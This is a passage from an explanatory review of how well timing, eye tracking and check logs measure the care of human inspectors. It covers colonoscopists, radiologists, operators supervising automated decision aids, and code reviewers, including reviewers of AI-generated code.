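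One remedy is to subtract the time spent on removal, which requires recording when each removal began and ended. Another is to measure a doctor's average inspection time only in patients with nothing to remove, then compare it with the doctor's detection rate across all patients. The second method can't show whether a particular examination was careful, but it keeps time spent on polyps out of the measure used to explain their detection. The same approach would work for code review, where writing up a fault takes time. An organisation could measure each reviewer's active review time on changes that needed no comments and compare it with the share of planted faults they catch.

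### Reported and measured times

Many hospitals rely on doctors to report their own withdrawal times. Bhandari and colleagues compared these reports with the timestamps of images taken during the procedure. In 9,960 procedures without polyps, the average withdrawal took 10.8 minutes according to the doctors and 8.8 according to the timestamps. The fastest quarter took up to eight minutes by the doctors' reports but only up to six by the timestamps. A two-minute error can therefore determine whether an examination appears to meet the current American figure.

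The doctors may not have been exaggerating, because Bhandari's clock started at the last image of the caecum and a doctor might reasonably include the time spent inspecting the caecum itself. Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisted documentation as a new focus for artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, note that there is no clear rule on whether to take the image on reaching the caecum or on leaving it. When they measured withdrawal time from video, the reported time was off by more than 20% in 33 of 50 examinations without any treatment.

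In *A prospective study evaluating an artificial intelligence-based system for withdrawal time measurement*, Kafetzis, Sodmann and colleagues (2025) checked 126 recordings frame by frame. Not counting time spent on biopsies and polyp removal, 25 of the examinations took less than six minutes, and doctors had overestimated the time in 88% of these. Overestimates are a particular problem for a minimum-time rule because they hide the examinations the rule is meant to catch. Some doctors may have forgotten to subtract the treatment time, and others may have entered their usual figure without looking at the clock.

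An AI system that recognised landmarks in the video was off by 2.2 minutes on average, compared with 4.2 for the doctors. The system was more accurate only in examinations with biopsies or polyp removal. In the others, the system and the doctors were both off by 2.3 minutes, so automatic timing does not guarantee accuracy.

### Timing doctors without telling them

*Monitoring colonoscopy withdrawal time significantly improves the adenoma detection rate* (Vavricka, Sulz and colleagues, 2016) describes a study at a Swiss hospital of how long doctors take to withdraw the colonoscope when they think nobody is timing them. Nurses with hidden stopwatches timed seven experienced doctors for four and a half months. The doctors were then told about the timing, which continued for another four and a half months.

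| | Secret timing | Open timing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 355 | 203 |
| Median withdrawal, nothing removed | 4.5 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Withdrawals under 6 minutes, nothing removed | 85.3% | 13.0% |
| Patients with an adenoma found | 21.4% | 36.0% |

Most examinations in the secret phase did not meet the six-minute guideline, about a decade after Barclay's study had made that figure well known. Once the doctors knew they were being timed, they slowed down and found adenomas in many more patients, which they would not have done by merely waiting for the time to pass.

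The Swiss doctors were much faster to begin with and so had more room to improve, which may explain why monitoring worked here when Sawhney's policy did not. Their typical examination took well under six minutes, while most at Sawhney's hospital already lasted at least seven. Sawhney's doctors may also have improved as soon as they heard about the policy, before the first compliance figures, in which case the study would have missed part of the effect.

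The Swiss comparison also has weaknesses. The open phase always came second, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. The doctors also examined 43% fewer study patients in the second phase, though both phases were the same length. This may reflect a lighter workload, which could have left more time for each patient, but it could equally reflect holidays or recruitment. The mix of patients is a less likely explanation, because the second phase included fewer men, who tend to have more adenomas.

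During the open phase, the doctors' estimates were close to the stopwatch times, with medians of 7 and 7.3 minutes respectively. They gave no estimates during the secret phase, so nobody knows whether they would have reported their 4.5-minute withdrawals accurately. A hospital that checks self-reports by openly timing a few examinations could easily overestimate how reliable the self-reports are.

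Monitoring can also change how doctors inspect. In another study, researchers video-recorded seven doctors, first secretly and then openly. The Philippine Star's *Colonoscopy quality up during video recording* (2012) reports that every doctor's quality score rose, although the changes in score and inspection time were statistically significant for only four. Rex considers the study convincing evidence that doctors generally know how to examine the bowel well but may not do so unless monitored. The newspaper adds that the improvement might fade if doctors came to believe nobody had time to watch the recordings.

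A Canadian study seems at first to show better detection without extra time. *Measuring the observer (Hawthorne) effect on adenoma detection rates* (Taghiakbari, Coman and colleagues, 2023) compared examinations that a research assistant observed and filmed with earlier, unobserved ones by the same four doctors. With the observer, the adenoma detection rate was higher (39.4% against 28.3%) and the withdrawal time was shorter (6.9 minutes against 8.0).

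However, the 6.9 minutes came from a stopwatch and the 8.0 from the doctors' own reports, which Taghiakbari and colleagues warn may be inaccurate. If those reports were two minutes too high, as they were in Southampton, the unobserved withdrawals took about six minutes, and the doctors slowed down when observed. The comparison therefore can't show whether the observer changed the doctors' speed, their technique or both.

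### Inspection time and detection among 107 doctors

*Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* (Khader, Artoul and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest of these studies to separate inspection from polyp removal. It analysed 31,780 colonoscopies from seven Israeli clinics, using times that software recorded automatically.

Khader and colleagues first compared individual procedures. Doctors found adenomas in 7.7% of the quarter of procedures with the shortest withdrawals and 36.5% of the quarter with the longest. Typical withdrawal times in the two groups were 3.4 and 12.3 minutes, so detection rose by about 3.2 percentage points per minute. But the longer times included polyp removal, so they also calculated each doctor's average time in examinations with no polyps and no tissue samples, and compared it with that doctor's detection rate in all examinations.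 Across 107 doctors, the correlation was 0.46, and each additional minute was associated with a detection rate about 1.5 percentage points higher, less than half the first estimate.

| Doctors, by inspection time in clean examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|
| Fastest quarter | 14.6% |
| Second quarter | 21.0% |
| Third quarter | 22.2% |
| Slowest quarter | 23.6% |

Most of the difference lies between the fastest quarter and the next, and the gains become small after about seven minutes. Khader and colleagues see their results as support for the American eight-minute standard, partly because the benefit of an extra minute peaked at 7.8 minutes. That peak is weak support because it comes from comparing individual procedures, and polyp removal distorts that comparison. The clean examinations fit a seven-minute target about as well as an eight-minute one.

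Khader and colleagues also argue that differences between doctors do not explain the link, because it became slightly stronger when they compared procedures only within the same doctor. But removing a polyp takes time whoever does it, so longer procedures could still be a result of finding polyps rather than the reason for it. The comparison across doctors avoids that problem but can't rule out that experienced doctors both inspect for longer and recognise more adenomas. The data did not include the doctors' years of experience.

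Inspection time accounted for only 19% of the variation in detection rates between doctors. Among the 44 doctors who averaged between six and eight minutes, detection rates ranged from 10.2% to 41.3%, so a manager could not tell from an average of seven minutes whether a doctor was among the best or the worst in the group.

Some of the automatic times were also wrong. In 2,173 procedures, the software had not confirmed when the colonoscope reached the caecum, and it usually recorded almost the whole procedure as withdrawal. These procedures had a median withdrawal time of 12.3 minutes, compared with 6.6 for the rest, although both groups typically took 13.2 minutes in total. Khader and colleagues found the error by dividing withdrawal time by total time, which gave about 1 in the faulty records and about 0.5 in the others.

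Leaving out the faulty records hardly changed the correlation, because they made up only 7% of the data. But the error in a single record could be large. If a doctor took nine minutes to reach the caecum and only four to withdraw, the software could log a 13-minute withdrawal, making the examination look like one of the most careful in the clinic.

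## Eye tracking in radiology: search, recognition and decision errors

Withdrawal time shows how long a doctor spent inspecting the bowel, but not where the doctor looked. An eye tracker can record this for images on a screen. Researchers have used eye trackers since the 1970s to study why radiologists fail to report tumours that they can easily see once someone points them out. In most of these cases, the radiologist's eyes had rested on the tumour.

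### From camera images to dwell time

A typical eye tracker shines near-infrared light at the eye and films it. As Krupinski and Borah explain, software finds the pupil and the light's reflection on the front of the eye, and uses their relative positions to work out where on the screen the person is looking. The trackers in the studies below recorded 50 to 1,000 screen positions per second.

The eyes jump from point to point because only the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, provides sharp vision. Software uses fixed rules to group the raw positions into fixations, the pauses between jumps. For example, it might count a fixation when the gaze stays within 50 pixels for at least 100 milliseconds (ms). Gaze dwell time is then a simple sum:

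gaze dwell time on a region = total duration of all fixations inside it

The region has to extend beyond the tumour because people can see things slightly to one side of where they are looking. The useful field of view is the area around a fixation in which a person can detect a given target, much like the visual lobe in the inspection model. Researchers measure it in degrees of visual angle, and one degree is about 9 mm on a screen 50 cm away.

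*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) cites an estimate that people can notice lung nodules, small round growths that may be cancer, within 3.5° of the point of fixation. It also cites a study in which detection fell by half when the nodule was 5° away. No single figure is right for every image, because people can notice a large, bright mass from much further away than a faint one.

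### The 1978 scheme

Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody recorded radiologists' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for nodules. In 1978 they published a way to classify each nodule that a radiologist had failed to report:

1. Draw a circle around the nodule, with a radius based on the useful field of view.
2. Add up the durations of all fixations inside the circle.
3. If there were none, the miss is a search error.
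4. If the total is below a set cut-off, it is a recognition error.
5. If the total reaches the cut-off, it is a decision error.

The idea is that a radiologist who misses a nodule after looking at it only briefly did not distinguish it from the surrounding ribs and blood vessels, while one who looked longer presumably noticed something but misjudged it.

About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. A log that recorded only whether the radiologist looked at the right place would therefore have shown nothing wrong in 70% of the misses.

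Later accounts disagree about the original thresholds. Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981), in *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning*, give the useful field of view as 3°. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (2019) gives a distance of 2.8° and a dwell-time cut-off of 600 ms, while Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, give the cut-off as 480 ms. If a radiologist looked at a nodule for 550 ms and missed it, the miss would be a recognition error under the 600 ms cut-off but a decision error under the 480 ms cut-off.

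### One miss under different settings

Suppose that a radiologist misses a nodule after making these five fixations (the figures are invented):

| Distance from the nodule | Duration |
|---|---|
| 7.0° | 250 ms |
| 4.1° | 280 ms |
| 2.4° | 300 ms |
| 1.4° | 230 ms |
| 1.2° | 310 ms |

With a radius of 1.5°, only the last two fixations count, for a dwell time of 540 ms. The miss is then a decision error with a 500 ms cut-off and a recognition error with a 600 ms one. Other radii give other results:

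| Radius | Dwell time | 500 ms cut-off | 600 ms cut-off | 1,000 ms cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0 ms | Search | Search | Search |
| 1.5° | 540 ms | Decision | Recognition | Recognition |
| 2.8° | 840 ms | Decision | Decision | Recognition |
| 5° | 1,120 ms | Decision | Decision | Decision |

Researchers have used all of these radii and cut-offs, or values close to them. According to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*, studies usually measure dwell time within 1°, but treat 5° as the furthest distance at which looking helps much in finding a nodule. *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* describes 5° as a common estimate of the field's diameter rather than its radius, which makes the area a quarter of the size. It uses 2.5° instead, partly because its participants were novices, who may take in less with each fixation.

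On a small image, the radius strongly affects how misses are classified. On the mammograms (breast X-rays) that Wolfe and colleagues used, a circle with a radius of 1.5° covers about 2% of the image and one with a radius of 5° covers about 21%. With the larger circle, few misses would count as search errors, because almost any reader would look somewhere inside it.

### Mammograms

Wolfe and colleagues applied the scheme to 17 people, most of them radiologists or trainee radiologists. Each read 80 mammograms, 60 of which showed a cancerous mass, and either clicked on a mass or declared the image normal. Wolfe and colleagues usually used a radius of 1.5° and set the cut-off at 480 ms, which they also round to 500 ms.

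| Misses | Search | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 1978 | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Mammograms, all misses | 34% | 27% | 39% |
| Mammograms declared normal | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Mammograms with a click in the wrong place | 40% | 29% | 31% |

Search errors were more common when the reader clicked in the wrong place, probably because the click ended the trial before the reader could reach the real mass. The share of each error type therefore depends partly on what makes readers stop searching.

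Wolfe and colleagues point out that the figures for mammograms declared normal exactly match those for experts in a 1996 study. But the three experts in that study missed only eight cancers in total, so the 25%, 25% and 50% represent two, two and four errors. The figures would not have matched exactly if the experts had missed one more or one fewer cancer.

They also estimated how much of each image people had taken in. Even when a reader's eyes were within 2° of a mass, the next eye movement went to it only about a third of the time, so we can't assume that people process everything in their useful field of view. They therefore gave each fixation a probability of taking in each nearby point. If one fixation has a 30% chance of taking in a point and another has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%.

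By this measure, readers who missed a mass and called the image normal had covered about as much of it as readers who correctly called an image normal. This held for assumed fields of both 2° and 5°, although the smaller field gave much lower coverage overall. A rule that flagged readings with low coverage would therefore have caught few of these misses. It might work better in real screening, where cancers are rare and readers may stop searching sooner.

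Readers were much less accurate on images that took longer to read (a correlation of −0.82 between reading time and accuracy), but slower readers were about as accurate as faster ones (a correlation of 0.08).

### CT scans

A chest CT scan gives radiologists far more to search than an X-ray does. In *Characterizing Search, Recognition, and Decision in the Detection of Lung Nodules* (Rubin, 2015), 13 radiologists read 40 scans containing 157 artificial nodules, each 5 mm wide. Part of the lung counted as searched if it was within about 3 cm of a point where the radiologist looked. On average, the radiologists searched 26.7% of the lung in 3 minutes and 16 seconds.

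The radiologists missed less than this suggests. Their gaze came within 3 cm of 55% to 91% of the nodules, depending on the radiologist. Because the researchers had placed the nodules at random, a radiologist whose gaze was unaffected by them would have come that close to only about 27%. The radiologists must have noticed many nodules from further away and then looked at them. Where they looked was therefore partly a result of what they had found, just as some colonoscopies take longer partly because the doctor finds polyps. This may also explain part of the 0.62 correlation between the share of the lung a radiologist searched and the share of nodules they found.

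Rubin's figures for two of the radiologists make it possible to separate search errors from the rest:

| | Weakest at reporting nodules near their gaze | Strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules near their gaze (of 157) | 100 | 124 |
| Of these, reported | 47 | 103 |
| Missed after looking nearby | 53 | 21 |
| Never near their gaze | 57 | 33 |

More than half of the misses by these two were search errors, compared with 30% in the 1978 study. Wu and Wolfe suspect that search errors generally make up a larger share of misses on CT scans, because there are more images to get through and each nodule is easier to see clearly. Rubin's 3 cm limit is not equivalent to the radius used for X-rays, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

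In the same data, 990 of the 992 correct detections by all 13 radiologists were close to a point where the radiologist had looked, but so were 48% of the nodules that the weakest radiologist missed. A gaze near a nodule therefore only about doubles the odds that this radiologist reported it, while the absence of one makes a report very unlikely, much like the unopened file in the earlier example.

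An important exception is a fault that people can recognise from the corner of the eye. *The effect of feedback on performance in a fracture detection task* (Donovan, Manning and colleagues, 2005), a study of wrist X-rays, found six cases in which experts correctly reported a fracture without ever fixating on it. Classifying misses also requires knowing where the fault is, so an organisation could apply the scheme to its own reviewers only by planting faults.

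### Seen and rejected, or never recognised

The main criticism of the scheme is that it infers what radiologists thought from how long they looked. A radiologist who looks at a nodule for a second and doesn't report it may have considered cancer and decided that the spot was a blood vessel, or may have found the area confusing without ever suspecting a nodule. According to the 2019 review, a long look can also reflect uncertainty before a wrong identification. The review cites a study in which radiologists looked at false alarms for longer than at the real nodules they found, so a long look isn't a reliable sign of correct recognition.

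Short looks are ambiguous too. In one experiment, Carmody and colleagues told three people where to look and showed them a chest X-ray for 60 to 480 ms. Their accuracy in identifying nodules levelled off at 84% after 180 ms. Recognising a nodule may take longer when nobody has pointed to it, but a radiologist could plausibly notice one and dismiss it in less than half a second. Under the scheme, this would count as a recognition error. A project summary from the National Cancer Institute describes the threshold for conscious recognition as arbitrary.

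Carmody and colleagues offered evidence that radiologists had noticed many of the nodules they missed. The researchers looked for comparative scans, in which the eyes rest on a nodule, move at least 5° away and then return. Radiologists seem to do this to compare a suspicious spot with normal anatomy, such as the end of a rib.

| Nodules | Share that received a comparative scan |
|---|---|
| Reported with high confidence | 19% |
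| Reported with moderate confidence | 55% |
| Reported with low confidence | 83% |
| Looked at but not reported | 86% |

The missed nodules received about as many comparisons as those the radiologists were unsure about, which suggests that the radiologists had suspected the missed nodules but decided not to report them. Chance is unlikely to explain the comparisons, because the researchers counted only 59 such returns to any part of the image in 94 viewings of normal images.

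This is good evidence that radiologists saw and rejected some of the nodules, but it doesn't validate the time cut-off, because it comes from the pattern of eye movements, which the cut-off ignores. It also comes from only four radiologists, who saw the same six nodules repeatedly. A return to a spot shows only that it attracted interest, not what the radiologist took it for. The 2019 review recommends finding that out by asking radiologists to describe what they see as they search or to mark every feature they consider.

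Average dwell times also suggest that radiologists give missed tumours more attention than normal areas. *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel, 1993) reports that in an earlier study radiologists looked at missed tumours for 2.44 seconds on average, compared with 0.51 seconds for normal areas and 2.76 seconds for tumours they reported.

DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, argue that radiologists can detect a nodule without being aware of it. They tracked the eyes of six experienced radiologists and six people without medical training as they searched 18 chest CT scans, nine of which contained a total of 16 nodules. The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules.

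| | At missed nodules | At normal tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, dwell time | 228 ms | 175 ms |
| Radiologists, pupil area | 1,446 pixels | 1,349 pixels |
| Untrained people, dwell time | 197 ms | 180 ms |
| Untrained people, pupil area | 1,426 pixels | 1,714 pixels |

Pupils widen with arousal as well as in dim light. Both differences were statistically significant for the radiologists, but neither was for the untrained group, so DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that radiological training lets people detect nodules non-consciously.

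The average dwell times for these looks differ, even though all are far below the 500 ms cut-off. If the result is right, some quick looks that the scheme classes as recognition failures involve partial recognition.

The evidence that training is responsible is weaker. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another does not show that the groups differ, especially with six people in each. The untrained group's pupil size differed by 288 pixels between nodules and normal tissue, three times the radiologists' difference and in the opposite direction. This difference was not significant, which shows how variable the measurements were. It is also hard to show that the detection was non-conscious, because a radiologist who noticed a nodule and quickly dismissed it might have the same dwell time and pupil response.

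The extra time may show that something registered without changing the verdict, as with the slower stereotyped answers in the reasoning experiment. A 53 ms difference between averages is also too small to show whether any single look was at a nodule.

### Showing radiologists where they looked

If radiologists look longer at tumours they miss, software could use their gaze to suggest where to look again. Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski tested this in 1990 with six radiology residents and 40 chest images, half of which contained nodules. The residents searched each image for 15 seconds. The software then circled every region they had looked at for more than one second in total, and they searched again. Their performance improved by 16%, while a second look without circles made no difference. Compared with that second look, the circles increased correct reports by 20% and reduced false ones by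 27%.

The improvement may have come from the circles rather than the gaze data. When the same researchers circled likely tumour locations without using anyone's gaze, performance rose by 21%. Krupinski and colleagues then compared several ways of showing residents faint tumours. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| How residents saw the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
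| Free search for 15 seconds | 0.50 |
| Location marked beforehand, image shown for 0.2 seconds | 0.61 |
| The same, with a circle on the image | 0.77 |

Residents who searched for 15 seconds did no better than guessing, but 0.2 seconds was enough for fairly good accuracy when a circle isolated the tumour's location. In another experiment, extending the view of a marked location from 0.2 to 2 seconds made no significant difference. Krupinski and colleagues suggest that the circle helps by separating the tumour from distracting anatomy. Gaze data could still help in choosing what to circle, because in real work nobody knows beforehand where the tumours are.

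Later attempts to use gaze feedback have mostly been disappointing. In the 2005 wrist study, experts and third-year radiography students became less accurate after seeing circles that marked where they had looked. Donovan and colleagues suggest that the second look made these readers doubt a fairly easy decision. The experiment had no group that took a second look without circles, so it can't show whether the circles themselves reduced accuracy.

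*Performance changes in lung nodule detection following perceptual feedback of eye movements*, a closer retest by Donovan, Manning and Crawford, did include a group that looked again without feedback. Feedback improved performance by only 3.3% overall. Most of the gain came from first-year students, who improved by 8.4%, and experienced readers did not benefit. First-year students in the group without feedback improved by 5.3%. That gain was not statistically significant, but with only five students in each group, the study can't show that feedback was better than looking again.

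Another kind of feedback aims to reduce search errors by showing people where they have not yet looked. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, tested several versions on 109 people without medical training. Only one of their six experiments found a benefit, and it disappeared when they repeated the experiment with more frequent targets. In the experiment with the apparent benefit, the software highlighted the target's location as neglected in only about 8% of the images that had a target, so it had few search errors to correct.

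In *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) asked students to find the cartoon character Waldo in crowded pictures. Accuracy improved when software revealed each part of the picture as they looked at it, but fell when it greyed out the parts they had already looked at. The students returned to the greyed-out parts less often, and may have looked away from some of them before noticing Waldo. Accuracy also fell when the software revealed the picture piece by piece at a fixed pace. In a final experiment with letters instead of Waldo, feedback had no effect.

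Forcing radiologists to cover the whole image doesn't seem to help either. Carmody and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists viewed chest X-rays in six separate sections. The radiologists found no more nodules than when they saw the whole image, and reported 37% more false ones, probably because they could no longer compare a suspicious spot with the rest of the chest. Wu and Wolfe think it would be foolish to make a radiologist look at every part of an image before moving on, because experts learn which areas they can safely skip.

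Gaze data may be most promising when combined with other information. CoRaX, a system described by the Radiological Society of North America in December 2025, uses a radiologist's gaze and written report to identify abnormalities they may have missed, and is meant to alert them only when necessary. Its developers tested it on simulated errors, some made by hiding random parts of the images. These tests can show whether CoRaX detects an omission, but not whether a radiologist who had looked at a tumour and rejected it would change their mind after an alert.

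## Looking without seeing: when attention to the right place still fails

A radiologist may look at a faint tumour and misjudge it because it resembles normal tissue. People can also look straight at something obvious and not notice it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, into a few slices of the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, and an eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. None of the 25 people without medical training who did the same task noticed it.

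The comparison is weak evidence that expertise helps. If training made no difference, there would still be about a 5% chance that all four people who noticed the gorilla were radiologists. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that expertise can even make people more likely to miss unexpected objects.

Missing a gorilla is not a failure at a radiologist's job, so researchers have also tested unexpected findings that matter to patients. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five studies of such misses in radiology, some of which used findings like a large breast mass. Similarly, a code reviewer checking that a function adds up an invoice correctly could overlook a line in the same function that sends the customer's details to a stranger.

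### How people miss what is in front of them

Road-safety researchers call these "looked but failed to see" errors, because drivers often say after a collision that they looked towards the motorcyclist or pedestrian but did not see them. In *Normal blindness*, Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) argue that such errors come from the ordinary workings of vision and happen to everyone.

One cause is that the eyes move on before people can identify everything near the point they are looking at. Suppose someone is searching for a T among many Ls, and 17 letters are close enough to recognise without moving the eyes. A fixation lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds, so at a plausible rate of 20 letters per second, the person identifies only four or five of the 17 before their eyes move. Even at the highest rate Wolfe and colleagues consider credible, the person identifies only 8 to 12.

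People may also stop examining an item before they have identified it. In one kind of experiment, people search for three particular objects, such as a certain shoe, and for anything in three categories, such as fruit. Recognising a lemon as a fruit takes longer than recognising the shoe. When the particular objects were much more common, people missed the category targets at seven times the rate they missed the particular objects. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that people got used to moving on after the short time they needed for the easy targets. A reviewer who mostly checks for one familiar mistake might similarly move on too soon to notice problems in a broad category such as "anything insecure".

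Looking for one thing can also draw people's attention away from another. Lung nodules are small, white and round, so a radiologist looking for them will tend to ignore a large black shape.

People are usually unaware of these failures. After looking at something for a quarter of a second, they tend to feel that they have seen and understood it, and they are bad at knowing where they have looked. A reviewer who ticks a box to confirm that they read the whole change may therefore be honestly mistaken.

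Some researchers think that people sometimes see the object and then forget it. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) suggests instead that people may notice more than they admit. It reports five experiments with about 25,000 participants in total. In the first, people saw a cross for 0.2 seconds and judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth try, a red line also appeared, and 28.6% of people said they noticed nothing unusual. But when the researchers told these people about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6% answered correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so the result is consistent with 27% of them knowing the answer and the rest guessing.

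People also seemed reluctant to say "yes" unless they were fairly sure. In another experiment, 29% of people shown an extra object said they hadn't noticed anything, while only 7% of people shown no extra object said they had. Nartker and colleagues suggest that inattention may weaken awareness without removing it. The result may not fully carry over to the gorilla, because a radiologist can look at it for as long as they like, while these objects were flashed briefly.

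Whether the reviewer saw nothing or half-noticed a fault and let it through makes little difference to an approval, but it could matter for how the software asks for the verdict. A reviewer might report a suspicion when asked a specific question, such as whether the change sends data to another server, but not when asked "Does anything look wrong?" These experiments did not test that on reviewers.

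*Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets mostly at random, so a second look can help. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) found that this was still largely true in crowded displays. The 34 participants missed a T about 31% of the time when it was in a tight group of Ls, and the results imply that a second look would catch about half of those misses.

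### Opening everything and following wrong advice

Someone reviewing an AI agent's work usually has a specific proposal to check and often has the information needed to check it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the closest laboratory parallel. In its first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When an alarm came on, each student had to identify which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. Fourteen students did this without help, and 42 had an automated aid that proposed a diagnosis.

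The students could check the diagnosis against readings such as tank levels and flow rates. Each reading was hidden until the student clicked on it, and then stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers had worked out beforehand which readings were necessary to confirm each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings and others three or four, while the hardest also required the student to adjust the system and watch the effect. The software logged which of these checks the student made between the alarm and the repair order. The score was the percentage of necessary checks made, so a student who opened two of four necessary readings would score 50%.

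The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row and then got one wrong. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses, but 18 of the 42 (43%) followed the wrong one. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 who followed the wrong advice had opened all the information they needed to reject it.

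Students who caught the error did not make a significantly different share of the necessary checks from those who missed it, but the two groups did differ significantly in how long they spent on each reading. Those who caught it spent longer per reading than they had on earlier faults, while the others spent about as long as usual. The students who caught it probably took longer because they had noticed the contradiction, so the experiment does not show that the others would have noticed it by looking longer.

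In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers examined what students who had checked everything had taken in. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students with an aid | 42 | 88 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
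| Of these, had checked everything necessary | 11 | 5 |

Four of the five students in the bottom right cell could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal. It would have been normal if the aid were right, but it was much too low. The fifth student remembered the contradictory readings but had followed the aid anyway, and could not clearly explain why. Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings.

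Manzey and colleagues conclude that most of the five had looked without paying attention. This is plausible, but it rests on very few people and on what they remembered. A student who notices that a reading contradicts the aid has a good reason to remember it, and one who took it in briefly might later reconstruct the reading from the diagnosis. The experiment had no eye tracker, so the evidence that the students looked at a reading is that they clicked to reveal it. A flight simulator study that the paper cites did record eye movements in a similar situation, and found that pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode and still made errors about the mode.

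Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed wrong advice (55%) had checked everything. Even if every student who caught the error had also checked everything, a complete record of checks would be only 1.8 times as common among them as among those who followed the advice (1/0.55). Such a record would raise the probability that a student caught the error from 50% to at most 64%. The likelihood ratio of 1.8 is close to the 1.6 assumed for opening a file in the invented example at the start, even though here the readings unambiguously contradicted the advice and the students had trained for hours.

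The share can vary a lot between experiments. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier studies, using the same kind of task, in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had not checked everything, so incomplete checking is still worth looking for in a log.

Seeing the aid fail early seems to have helped. In the second experiment, the aid gave every student a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and gave half of them one at the start too. Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. The students with the early failure also made more of the necessary checks while the aid was right (97% compared with 92%, in the groups that worked with it for longest). The difference in checking is small next to the difference in errors, so these students may also have paid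 more attention to what they opened. Planting faults might therefore make reviewers more careful as well as measure how careful they are, although both groups were small and the sessions lasted hours rather than months.

### Eye tracking of code reviewers

Eye tracking could show whether a reviewer read the faulty line or only had it on screen. Researchers have used it to study code review for years, but have seldom tested whether gaze predicts which bugs a reviewer will find.

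A 2017 study by Chandrika and colleagues found that people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs. As with tumours, people probably also look for longer at bugs they have already spotted. A later study of code comprehension found that total review time did not depend on whether the code's logic was correct. A fault therefore does not automatically make a reader look at the code for longer.

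In 2020, Bertram and colleagues found that when they presented a code change as machine-generated, reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests. More recently, researchers have studied how people respond to code from AI models.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java programs containing faulty code written by GitHub Copilot, and told half of them where the code came from. The informed half searched the code more and corrected it more successfully, but reported a heavier mental workload. The comparison shows that knowing the source can improve both searching and results, but not that the extra searching caused the better results, because the informed half also used Copilot more often for repairs.

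*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 32 software practitioners were asked to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by an AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, which separated the effect of the label from the quality of the code.

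Participants looked at labelled code for longer, especially when it was complex. For one six-line passage, the label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15. For a 25-line passage, it added 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. The average length of eye jumps within a passage hardly changed. Khojah and colleagues treat shorter jumps as a sign of more thorough reading, so they conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

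The data don't fully support that conclusion. If a reviewer's eyes rest on the code for longer but jump the same distance, the reviewer may have read the same lines twice, which could well help them find a fault. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether participants found them, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time improved anyone's verdict.

The extra time may not have come from the AI label alone. Each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants said they used it. Some went back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether they matched, a sensible check that takes time. Unlabelled passages had no prompt to compare. Repeating the experiment with the label but no prompt would show how much of the extra time came from each.

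Gaze can also change while decisions stay the same. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed six Java patches that the researchers had labelled as high or low priority. Students made more visual effort on high-priority patches, and the label also affected how long they took and where they looked, but not whether they accepted a patch. Labelling the author as senior or junior also changed where students looked, but did not significantly change their performance. An organisation that sees reviewers looking harder at urgent changes therefore cannot assume that they will reject more of the bad ones.

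Programmers do not always look more closely at AI output. *GazeCopilot* (2025) cites studies in which they paid less attention to AI suggestions. The difference may come from the task, because programmers who accept suggestions while coding are mainly trying to write the code, while the participants in Khojah and colleagues' experiment were only reviewing.

### What gaze adds and what it costs

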